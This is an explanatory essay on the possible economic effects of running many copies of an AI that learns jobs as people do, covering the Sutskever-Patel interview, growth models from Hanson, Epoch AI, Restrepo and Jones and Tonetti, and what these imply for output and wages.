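# Economic effects of deploying many copies of an AI that learns as well as people do

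## What is claimed, and the economics needed to judge it

A country now gains workers slowly, by raising and schooling them or by admitting them from abroad. If an AI system could learn any job about as well as a capable person, and its owner could copy it, a firm could add workers as fast as it could add computers. AI researchers and economists disagree about how much more a country would then produce, how soon, and who would benefit. Some expect growth many times faster than any large economy has achieved, while others expect it to stay near 2 percent a year.

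A *copy* is one running instance of a trained AI model. A developer can train a model once and run many copies of it at the same time. *On-the-job learning*, which AI researchers usually call continual learning, means lasting improvement at a job through doing it, after the initial training ends. *Pooled learning* means that the developer makes what one copy has learned available to all the others.

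### The exchange between Sutskever and Patel

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*). Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI research, and was chief scientist of OpenAI until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which at the time of the interview had raised $3 billion and was doing only research.

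Sutskever began by criticising the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine that can do whatever people can do. He said a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and picks up the rest by continual learning. He compared the AI he has in mind, which would learn in the same way, to a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows very little and whom you send off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel summarised this as a mind that can learn every job and joins an organisation as a new employee does, rather than one that can already do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

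A finished expert would have its full economic value on the day of release, whereas a learner would at first make mistakes and take up the time of whoever corrects them. Patel guessed that a new hire at SSI takes about six months to become net productive. Neither man said how long the AI would need to learn a job, though the speed of any boom depends on it.

An AI that learns as well as a person does not exist yet. Sutskever said that present models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and cited a teenager who can drive after ten hours of practice as an example of human learning. He estimated that such an AI was 5 to 20 years away. The Decoder (2025) reported that he later qualified his remarks about the limits of simply building bigger models, writing that the models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing.

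Patel then offered two ways in which such a learner might become superhuman. It might get good enough at AI research to redesign itself. Or, without any redesign, copies might learn different jobs throughout the economy at the same time and combine what they had learned. One model would then know how to do every job, which no person can, because people cannot merge their minds. Patel had published this second idea in June, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), and called it a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* puts self-improvement first. In its scenario, AI research speeds up inside a data centre, and AIs spread through the economy and become expert in thousands of fields only afterwards.

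Sutskever was asked whether he expected broad deployment to cause an intelligence explosion, but he talked about economic growth instead. He said that once there are many AIs that can learn quickly, there will be strong pressure to deploy them, though he thought regulation might prevent it. Against that pressure, he noted that the world is very big and that different things in it move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster, but said the outcome was hard to predict.

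Sutskever called rapid growth likely but *very* rapid growth only very possible, and he expected it to last "for some time", which allows for a boom that ends. He gave no growth rate and did not explain which rules count as friendly. He also did not address pooled learning, so that part of the claim is Patel's.

### Six conditions

Neither man set the claim out in steps, but it breaks into six.

1. The AI learns jobs as people do. Patel has a usable test: an AI video editor should, after six months, understand his channel, its audience and his own tastes as well as a human editor would. He would bet at even odds on AI reaching that standard across white-collar work by 2032. The models he was using in 2025 failed it, because whatever they picked up about his style was gone when the session ended. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that fast growth needs this condition at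 all. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* he argues that models stuck without continual learning could still transform the economy, since people would build around what the models can do. If he is right, a failure here closes one road to rapid growth and leaves others open. Globes, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, reported in August 2026 that SSI was close to releasing a model that changes its own weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) as it reads. The launch date came from an investor and the description from unnamed experts, so the report is thin evidence.

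2. Copies are many and cheap. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that filling a role with AI would cost only the computing capacity the copy uses, because the developer can spread the cost of training over every copy. A billion dollars of training spread over a million copies comes to a thousand dollars each. (He is "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.) Some roles would still be expensive: he thinks Google might sensibly spend 100 billion dollars a year on computing for one AI chief executive. A count of copies can also mislead, since a copy may be slow or able to do only part of a job. The better unit is the *digital worker*, an amount of AI capacity equal to one person's working day on tasks AI can do. Estimates of how many the world's computers could supply vary with the assumptions behind them.

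3. Learning is pooled. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* takes up a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised copies go out to work and bring their lessons back to a central model that trains on them in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would meet much that the others had missed. Ownership could shrink the pool too. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay predicts that once labour is easy to copy, a firm's advantage will lie in its own knowledge and data, which gives the firm a reason to keep its copies' lessons at home. Sutskever, for his part, expects AI companies to specialise, because a latecomer will not want to pay again for learning that a rival already has. Patel objected that one company could set a copy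 to learn every job; Sutskever granted that the argument was valid and said his intuition still ran strongly the other way. Rapid growth may not need pooling in any case. A million copies that learned separately would still be a million extra workers, only dearer to train.

4. Firms and laws allow wide deployment. Economists call the spread of a technology to firms and countries that did not develop it *diffusion*, and it is often slow. Patel thinks AI labour would spread faster than hiring does. A new copy, he writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes, and an employer who has vetted one copy knows what the next will be like, whereas a human hire is always something of a gamble. That covers the employer's side of the matter only. A copy that learned medicine in a week would still have no licence to practise it.

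5. Output then rises fast. "Fast" needs a number, and much of the literature reserves the term *explosive growth* for output growth above about 30 percent a year. At the other end stands Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and who told Patel in October 2025 that AGI would blend into 2 percent growth. The review *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports this view and finds it indefensible. Even Sutskever does not think that output rises in step with the number of copies in every kind of work. When Patel asked what research would gain from copies of Sutskever himself, he expected diminishing returns, because research wants people who think differently from one another.

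6. The gains are uneven between sectors, people and countries. Sutskever's remark about rules concerned countries. Unevenness between sectors follows from his point that different things move at different speeds. As for people, Patel asked why the benefits would not all go to whichever company got its learner working first, and Sutskever replied that rivals would produce something similar and push prices down, as they have so far. Lower prices help the customers of AI companies, but they are no comfort to a worker whose wage has to compete with them. The gains could be very lopsided even if condition 5 failed and growth stayed modest.

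### The economic terms

Growth rates compound, which makes them easy to misjudge. The table starts each economy at an output of 100.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 122 |
| 15 percent | 5 | 405 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 1,379 |

A temporary boom can have a large and permanent effect on the level of output. If output grew by 15 percent a year for five years and then went back to growing by 2 percent, it would double during the boom and remain about 80 percent higher than if it had grown by 2 percent throughout. Growth after the boom would be no faster than before it, so evidence of a higher level of output is not enough to show a lasting rise in the growth rate.

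A *production function* is a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is $Y = A K^{0.4} L^{0.6}$, where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, computers), $L$ is labour, and $A$ stands for everything else that makes the inputs productive. In an economy with 100 workers and an output of 100, doubling the workers multiplies output by $2^{0.6}$, to only about 152, because the new workers have to share the old machines. Doubling the machines as well raises output to 200. This function has constant *returns to scale*, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Returns are increasing if output more than doubles and decreasing if it less than doubles. Increasing returns usually come from ideas, since a second factory can use a discovery without anyone having to make it again, and pooled learning would be somewhat similar. The formal growth argument depends largely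 on what happens when investment can buy labour as well as capital.

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the $A$ in the formula, and its growth is the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year when capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. The inputs account for 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points, and TFP for the remaining 1.2. AI copies would be hard to identify in such accounts because statisticians count data centres as capital and people as labour. A boom from running more copies might therefore show up largely as rapid growth in capital.

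The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In the example it is 60 percent, provided each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. Now suppose that the second hundred workers are digital and can replace the human hundred perfectly. With the old stock of machines, output is 152 and labour of both kinds earns 91 of it, but the humans do only half the work. They receive about 45, where they used to receive 60. Output has risen by half and each person's wage has fallen by a quarter. If the machines double too, output is 200 and the humans are back at 60, a share of 30 percent, and the whole gain has gone to whoever owns the machines and the copies. (Those may be the same people, of course, if workers hold shares.)

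Perfect replacement is one extreme of the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily one input or task can stand in for another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio in which they use two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 percent. Its effect on growth is easiest to see with two tasks, $X$ and $Z$, that count equally:

$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}Z^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$, with $\rho = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$.

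Output is 1 when both tasks are at 1. Suppose AI then raises $X$ a hundredfold while $Z$ stays at 1. If σ is 2, output rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{XZ}$ and output rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, output rises only to 1.98, and no further increase in $X$ can raise it above 2.

Much of the tension between Sutskever's two arguments depends on the value of σ. If output cannot do without the slow-moving parts of the world, σ between those parts and the work AI does is below 1, and output has a ceiling however many copies are deployed. Economists call a task that limits total output in this way a *weak link*. The ceiling rises only if something speeds up the slow parts too, which may be what Sutskever was about to say in his unfinished sentence about the AI.

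## Growth theory when workers can be copied

In the standard account of growth, people can accumulate capital by saving, but they cannot accumulate labour. Suppose output is $Y = AK^{0.4}L^{0.6}$, with technology ($A$) and the number of workers ($L$) held constant. If the economy doubles its machines ($K$), output rises by a factor of $2^{0.4}$, or about 1.32, so output per machine falls by about a third. After ten doublings, output per machine is a sixty-fourth of its starting level, while wear and tear still destroys the same fraction of machines every year. Eventually everything people save goes into replacing worn-out machines and growth stops, so lasting growth has to come from more people or better technology.

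Now let firms buy workers. Suppose a copy that does one person's work costs $c$ to set up, and firms divide their accumulated wealth $W$ between machines and copies so as to get the most output. With these exponents they put 40 percent into machines and 60 percent into copies, so $K = 0.4W$ and, once copies far outnumber people, $L = 0.6W/c$. The production function then becomes

$Y = 0.51\,A\,c^{-0.6}\,W$.

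Doubling wealth now doubles output, however rich the economy already is, because the new machines come with new workers to run them. If people save a fraction $s$ of output, wealth grows at a rate of $0.51\,s\,A\,c^{-0.6}$, minus wear and tear. This rate does not fall as the economy gets bigger, so growth continues without any improvement in technology. The rate depends on how much people save and what a copy costs. If $c$ halves, growth before wear and tear is about 50% faster.

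### Cheaper computers as cheaper workers

The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built an early model of this kind. He took an ordinary growth model and redefined labour as the sum of human labour and the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it. He also made a cautious assumption that the derivation above does not make: doubling every input less than doubles output. His formula for steady growth is

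$g = \dfrac{g_A + \tilde{\alpha}\, g_H + \tilde{\gamma}\, g_P}{1 - 0.5 - \tilde{\gamma}}$.

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of general technology (1 percent a year), $g_H$ is population growth (1.5 percent a year) and $g_P$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson assumes these prices halve every two years, a continuously compounded rate of about 35 percent a year. The weights are $\tilde{\alpha}$ for work that only people do, $\tilde{\gamma}$ for work that computers do, and 0.5 for all other capital.

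While intelligent machines are too expensive to be worth buying, human labor has a weight of 0.25 in production ($\tilde{\alpha}$), ordinary computers have a weight of 0.02 ($\tilde{\gamma}$), and output grows 4.3 percent a year. Once the machines are worth buying, the human weight shifts to computers, so $\tilde{\alpha}$ falls to zero and $\tilde{\gamma}$ rises to 0.27. Growth then jumps to 45 percent a year, and world output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

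Nearly all of that jump depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If $g_P$ is zero, the formula gives 4.3 percent growth even with machine intelligence, the same rate Hanson started from. If prices halve every two and a half years instead of every two, it gives 37 percent. Because his model has diminishing returns, growth stays high only if copyable workers keep getting cheaper, whereas in the simpler derivation they only have to be cheap.

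Hanson also modeled a case in which some jobs are reserved for people. If the weight on human labor falls to 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months, which is still explosive growth. But his production function assumes that other work can substitute fairly well for scarce human work. If human work were harder to replace, it would hold growth back much more.

### A worked example

Hanson compared two steady states, but the years in between may matter more to anyone watching for a boom. Suppose output is proportional to (humans + copies)$^{0.6}$, with 100 humans, a fixed stock of other capital, and a number of copies that doubles every year.

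| Copies during the year | Output growth, other capital fixed | Output growth, other capital keeping pace with labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.6 percent | 1 percent |
| 8 to 16 | 4.4 percent | 7 percent |
| 32 to 64 | 14 percent | 24 percent |
| 100 to 200 | 27.5 percent | 50 percent |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 47 percent | 91 percent |
| Limit | 52 percent | 100 percent |

The number of copies grows at the same rate throughout, but for the first three years the copies add at most 2.3 percent a year to output, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary good years. By the eighth year, growth is above 30 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. By the table's arithmetic, such a gap has little effect on output until the AI total begins to rival the human one, and the paper's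 argument for faster technological progress starts from that point.

Growth in the middle column can never exceed 52 percent, the gain from doubling labour alone. The right-hand column removes that limit, but an economy could not easily reach the growth rates it shows. Suppose capital starts at three years' worth of output and people invest a fifth of output in new machines. Capital then grows by about 7 percent in the first year, while the number of copies doubles. For that rate of investment to double capital in a year, annual output would have to be five times the capital stock, and it starts at only a third of the capital stock. Capital grows faster as output rises, but for many years the economy's growth would stay closer to the middle column.

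### What a copy may cost

The example leaves out who pays for the copies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, include that bill. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at the research institute Epoch AI, used a model like the one at the start of this section, but with an exponent of 0.7 on labour and figures for the American economy. They held technology constant and let savings pay for both machines and AI workers. In their model growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

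$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$ dollars.

With a saving rate of 20 percent, explosive growth requires that a copy cost no more than 15,000 dollars. A published best guess is that the brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ computer operations a second. That much computing on the AI chips of 2023 would also cost about 15,000 dollars, so the condition is only just met.

Small changes in the assumptions can make explosive growth look likely or unlikely. A higher estimate of the brain's computing, $10^{16}$ operations a second, makes each copy ten times as expensive, and the same formula gives growth of about 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at the prices they used. They also treat wear and tear as negligible. If equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year, the saving rate would have to be 40 percent, which some East Asian countries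 have reached. Their cost estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years, so the higher saving rate is probably the relevant one. On the other hand, they estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would make computing ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. An AI might also need more or less computing than a brain. They do not strongly endorse the calculation, which leaves out robots and any rise in chip prices from the extra demand.

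Erdil and Besiroglu take one criticism of the model more seriously. If the world's population doubled, output might double too without making anyone better off. But copies do not consume what they make, so the same number of people would have to consume all the extra output, and it may be harder to give each person ten times as much than to provide for ten times as many people. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but answer that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the country's richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. That leaves room for a very large boom, though perhaps not for one that continues after people reach that standard.

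### Training once and running many copies

So far a doubling of inputs has at most doubled output. Epoch AI argues that doubling the inputs to an AI workforce can more than double its output. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, which improves every copy. By contrast, a company that pays for twice as much schooling for one employee improves only that employee.

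The size of the effect depends on how far extra training compute, $T$, can replace inference compute, $I$, which is the computing used to run the trained model. Epoch AI assumes that doubling $I$ doubles output, and that multiplying $T$ by ten cuts the $I$ needed for the same output by a factor of $10^c$. (Here $c$ is an exponent, not the cost of a copy.) Output is then proportional to $I \times T^{c}$, so doubling all the chips, which doubles both $I$ and $T$, multiplies output by $2^{1+c}$. Epoch AI's earlier work puts $c$ near 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and at that value twice the chips produce four times the output. At $c = 0.5$ they would produce 2.8 times as much, and at $c = 0$ output would only double, in proportion to the chips.

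If the AIs also make chips, growth accelerates. In Epoch AI's toy economy, the only output is chips, which all go into training or running AIs and never wear out. Each time the stock of chips doubles, the amount of training doubles too, and the growth rate rises by a factor of $2^c$. However, the tradeoff between training and inference usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and every product needs some minimum amount of computing. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns to last only for some number of doublings. It also assumes stable prices, although much more AI output would lower the price of whatever AIs produce. Pooled learning would presumably add to the increasing returns.

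### More researchers and more ideas

Shared ideas raise returns even when workers can't be copied. Economists think this is why growth has lasted, but the supply of ideas has depended on the number of researchers, which has grown slowly. Ideas also get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates for the United States that imply doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25% (a factor of $2^{0.32}$).

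Doubling research raises productivity by about a quarter, a factor of $2^{0.32}$, which is not enough by itself to fund the next doubling. But if output can buy production workers and machines as well as researchers, investment also increases production directly. Suppose doubling machines and workers multiplies output by $2^{\beta}$. Doubling research as well then multiplies output by $2^{\beta + 0.32}$. Growth accelerates if this more than doubles output, which requires $\beta$ above 0.68. With constant returns, $\beta$ is 1, and each doubling of inputs multiplies output by about 2.5. So growth would still accelerate even if production had quite strongly diminishing returns.

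In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several kinds of research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of two feedback loops overcomes the diminishing returns to ideas. In the technological loop, a discovery in one sector makes research in others more productive, as better chips do for software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model goes to infinity. No real economy can do that, so the six-year figure is better read as a sign of how little restrains growth in the model than as a forecast.

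*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also models fully automated science but finds no growth explosion. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that the world's computing capacity grows at a steady rate that does not depend on output. If AI does only production work, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing. If AI also does science, and the returns to research are as low as the 0.32 above implies, output grows about a third faster than computing. Growth could still be very fast if computing grows fast, but it would not keep accelerating. In the models that do explode, a richer economy builds chips faster, which makes it richer again. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether chip factories and power stations can expand as fast as the money available to build them.

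Research may also be harder to divide among many workers than these models allow. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, standard models implausibly assume that any number of researchers can work side by side, so that every doubling of their number speeds progress by the same proportion. The article still finds a technological explosion probable. Sutskever has a similar doubt about the value of many copies of himself.

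None of this requires an AI to redesign itself, and the cost calculation does not require new ideas either. Self-improvement is a separate and less certain route to faster growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. He finds that this requires two returns to research to both exceed 1. He estimates the return in capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) at 3.45. His estimate for the return in efficiency (the research AI does per unit of computing) is only 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulation runs. Even if it did not, a firm could still buy more copies of an AI that had learned its jobs. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review growth models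 and conclude that automating production could be enough to raise growth sharply. Automating research would raise it further, but might not be enough on its own.

### Objections and odds

Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen and judge most of them unlikely to prevent it.

They expect regulation of AI to resemble the control of nuclear weapons more than that of nuclear power. It would have some effect but be imperfect, because any country that holds back gives up so much. They cite Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers at home. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament gave up the bans. This precedent is about keeping a technology from spreading to other countries, and it is weaker evidence on whether a country can restrain the technology at home, as many have done with nuclear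 power.

Land and energy will eventually limit growth. Buildings and towns cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the planet carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use. On these figures, output could rise about a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take less than 18 years. An explosive phase could therefore be short, which fits Sutskever's expectation of rapid growth "for some time". The speed of construction could limit growth sooner. China, the fastest large catch-up on record, has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and reached 15 percent in its best year, half the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

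Automation might also come so gradually that growth never spikes. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a ten-thousandfold rise in output spread over 80 years, which is 12 percent growth a year. They think 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible pace, and over 35 years the same rise would average 30 percent a year. But this rise is a hundred times more than the land would allow at today's efficiency, so the example implicitly depends on better technology.

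Overall, they put the odds at about even that AI brings widespread automation and then explosive growth by the end of this century. Since that figure includes the chance that such AI never arrives, they must think explosive growth is more likely than not if it does. They warn against holding the estimate with much confidence, because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. The warning seems right, because the models give similar results largely by sharing the assumption that output can be used to create more labour, and economists have no example of an economy in which it could.

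### Wages when a copy can do any job

Once a copy can do a job, no employer has reason to pay a person more than the copy costs to use. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's cost model, wealth at the threshold grows by 30 percent a year out of a saving rate of 20 percent, so annual output must be one and a half times wealth. Competition gives every investment the same return, so a copy that cost 15,000 dollars earns 22,500 dollars a year. A person doing the same work would earn that too, which is well below the average American wage. If copies became cheaper, growth would speed up and the human wage would fall further, by about a fifth each time the cost of a copy halved.

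Wages fall more steeply in Hanson's model. As long as intelligent machines are too expensive to buy, wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Once firms start buying the machines, wages fall as fast as computer prices, by half every two years in his example. They could drop below what a person needs to live on, which could ruin people who have only their labour to sell. People who own a fixed share of the capital would see their incomes rise rapidly.

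In Restrepo's model total wages do not fall. He too finds that a person's pay is eventually tied to the computing needed to replace them, but computing stays scarce enough to be valuable. To show that workers as a group do not lose, he imagines a few of them moving to a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before AI. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, total output would rise when they left, and an efficient economy has no such gains left to make. As Restrepo points out, the argument works if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land and machines were scarce too, workers who left would have to outbid the AI economy for them. In Hanson's model people do need other capital, and the diminishing returns suggest that something else, such as land, is in fixed supply. That probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

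Even in Restrepo's model, the labour share of income falls towards zero. It can be no larger than the amount of computing needed to replace all workers, divided by the sum of that amount and the computing that actually exists. If computers could do nine times the work of the whole human population, the labour share would be at most 10 percent.

Some workers would lose even if total wages rose. Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough of it to make automation worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If computing power is plentiful and AI's ability is the limit, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. People with a skill that AI lacks earn a premium until AI learns the last task that requires that skill, and then their pay drops suddenly. An AI that could learn any job in a few months, run on abundant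 computers, would produce this second kind of transition in one occupation after another.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) argue that wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation leaves workers competing for the remaining tasks, which lowers wages, while more capital makes each worker more productive. If there are always enough harder tasks that AI cannot yet do, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how difficult human work can get and AI reaches it, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation advances faster than capital accumulates. An AI that can learn every job fits the second case, unless people want something from other people that no machine can supply.

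Hanson and Restrepo disagree about that exception. Hanson allows that customers may attach status to service by a real human. If such work keeps a constant share of spending, its wage rises with the economy. Restrepo thinks enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless AI could match the best in the world. In his model, humans keep some jobs because automating them would cost more than it was worth, but the cost of automating those jobs still caps their wages.

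## Growth theory when some tasks cannot be automated

Growth explodes in models like Erdil and Besiroglu's because copies can do any work that output requires. Many economists accept the mathematics but doubt this premise. They treat production as a long list of necessary tasks, and work out what happens when AI does most of them very well but cannot do the rest. Michael Kremer developed a theory of this kind in 1993. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he was partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle.

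### What free tasks are worth

The two-task formula extends to $N$ equally weighted tasks:

$Y = \left(\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_i Y_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$, where $\rho = (\sigma-1)/\sigma$ as before.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as a task's output grows to infinity, its term in the sum falls to zero. The other terms don't change, so total output stays finite.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is the reciprocal of the average of $1/Y_i$ across tasks. If every $Y_i$ starts at 1, output is also 1. If AI then makes $Y_i$ unlimited for a share $s$ of the tasks, their $1/Y_i$ terms go to zero, the average falls from 1 to $1-s$, and output rises to $1/(1-s)$.

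This calculation assumes that the people who used to do the free tasks stop working. If they instead move to the remaining tasks and are just as good at them, each remaining task has $1/(1-s)$ times as many workers as before, and output rises by that factor again, to $1/(1-s)^2$ times its original level. At other values of σ, the exponent on $1/(1-s)$ is $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$ if these workers stay idle and $1/(1-\sigma)$ if they move.

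| Share of tasks that become free | Output at σ = 0.5, workers stay | Output at σ = 0.5, workers move | Output at σ = 0.3, workers stay | Output at σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the first row well known. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In a May 2026 talk to Stanford business school alumni, Jones estimated that infinite software would make the United States about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of its GDP.

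The same reasoning can give modest gains even for much larger changes. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti consider an AI that does all cognitive work for free. They assume that this work accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. Output then rises by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3, rises by half at σ = 0.5, and more than triples at σ = 0.75. The published version of Jones's essay includes a similar case, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs. Conversable Economist reports the gain in that case as 19 percent, which is the figure the formula gives at σ = 0.2.

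These calculations assume that workers do not move to other work, so they understate the gains after a few years. They also assume an AI that is infinitely good at a fixed set of tasks. Jones's infinite software, for example, only does more of what software already does. This example shows why speed at a few tasks is not enough, but it is a poor guide to the value of an AI that could learn any job, because such an AI would keep adding to the set of automated tasks.

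### Seventy years of automation in the United States

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much past growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. The newest version is 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, and according to its title page, the numbers may change.

In their model, a firm can use people or machines for each task, and it switches to machines when they become cheaper. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving and people hardly do. If AI copies followed this pattern, a firm that replaced an accountant with an equally expensive copy would add nothing to national output that year, and the benefit would arrive as copies got cheaper. This result depends on machines becoming competitive gradually. If AI learned accountancy when copies already cost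 a tenth of an accountant's salary, output would jump at once.

The data are official American figures on output, capital, labour and income shares. They cover the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. They don't show when machines took over a given task, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them. For each sector, they asked it to list a hundred or more essential tasks that people were already doing in 1950. They then asked what fraction of each task firms had automated by successive dates about ten years apart.

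By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". In the prompt they print for the motor industry, they ask what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agricultural version. They have not yet repeated the queries to see how much the answers vary.

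Jones and Tonetti also assume that σ is 0.3 and that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour is most expensive. It follows that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They then imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, compared with the actual 42 percent, and making those tasks cheaper still would have added little to growth.

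The 87 percent figure depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent, meaning productivity would have shrunk, if σ is 0.5. The figure also depends heavily on a chatbot's account of the history of automation. If automation went at half the pace the chatbot reported, the machines' minimum lead over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case.

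The case for a σ well below 1 is stronger. Studies of how readily firms substitute machines for labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this model the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that. Data on computers also suggest a low σ. Their share of income in private business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though the quantity of computing power grew enormously. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, that share would have risen. But most of this evidence comes from machines that did particular jobs, and σ could differ for AI that does many jobs.

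### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti next project the process into the future. In their model, people spend a fixed share of output on research, which improves machines a great deal but people by only 0.5 percent a year. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at the same rate as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth. Growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks will always need people.

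In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run American rate, so a real economy that switched to this path today would reach each milestone some years later.

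The estimates have changed between drafts, but the basic contrast between a slow path and a fast one remains. Jones and Tonetti projected income 19 percent above trend by 2060 in an earlier version and 13 percent above in version 0.4. In the May talk, Jones showed growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case, up from an earlier estimate of just under 10 percent.

Their analysis also explains why the long run is so hard to predict. If total output grows by 1 percent, the additional research and automation eventually raise output per person by some percentage, which they call Φ. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at

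$g = \dfrac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$,

where $n$ is population growth, here 1 percent a year. In the slow simulation Φ is 0.95. The formula then gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get near it. With Φ at 0.90 the answer would be 9 percent, and with Φ at 0.99 it would be 99 percent. Above 1, growth never settles and eventually explodes; in the fast simulation Φ is 2.06. Historical data this rough cannot distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. They are better evidence about the next few decades than about where growth ends up.

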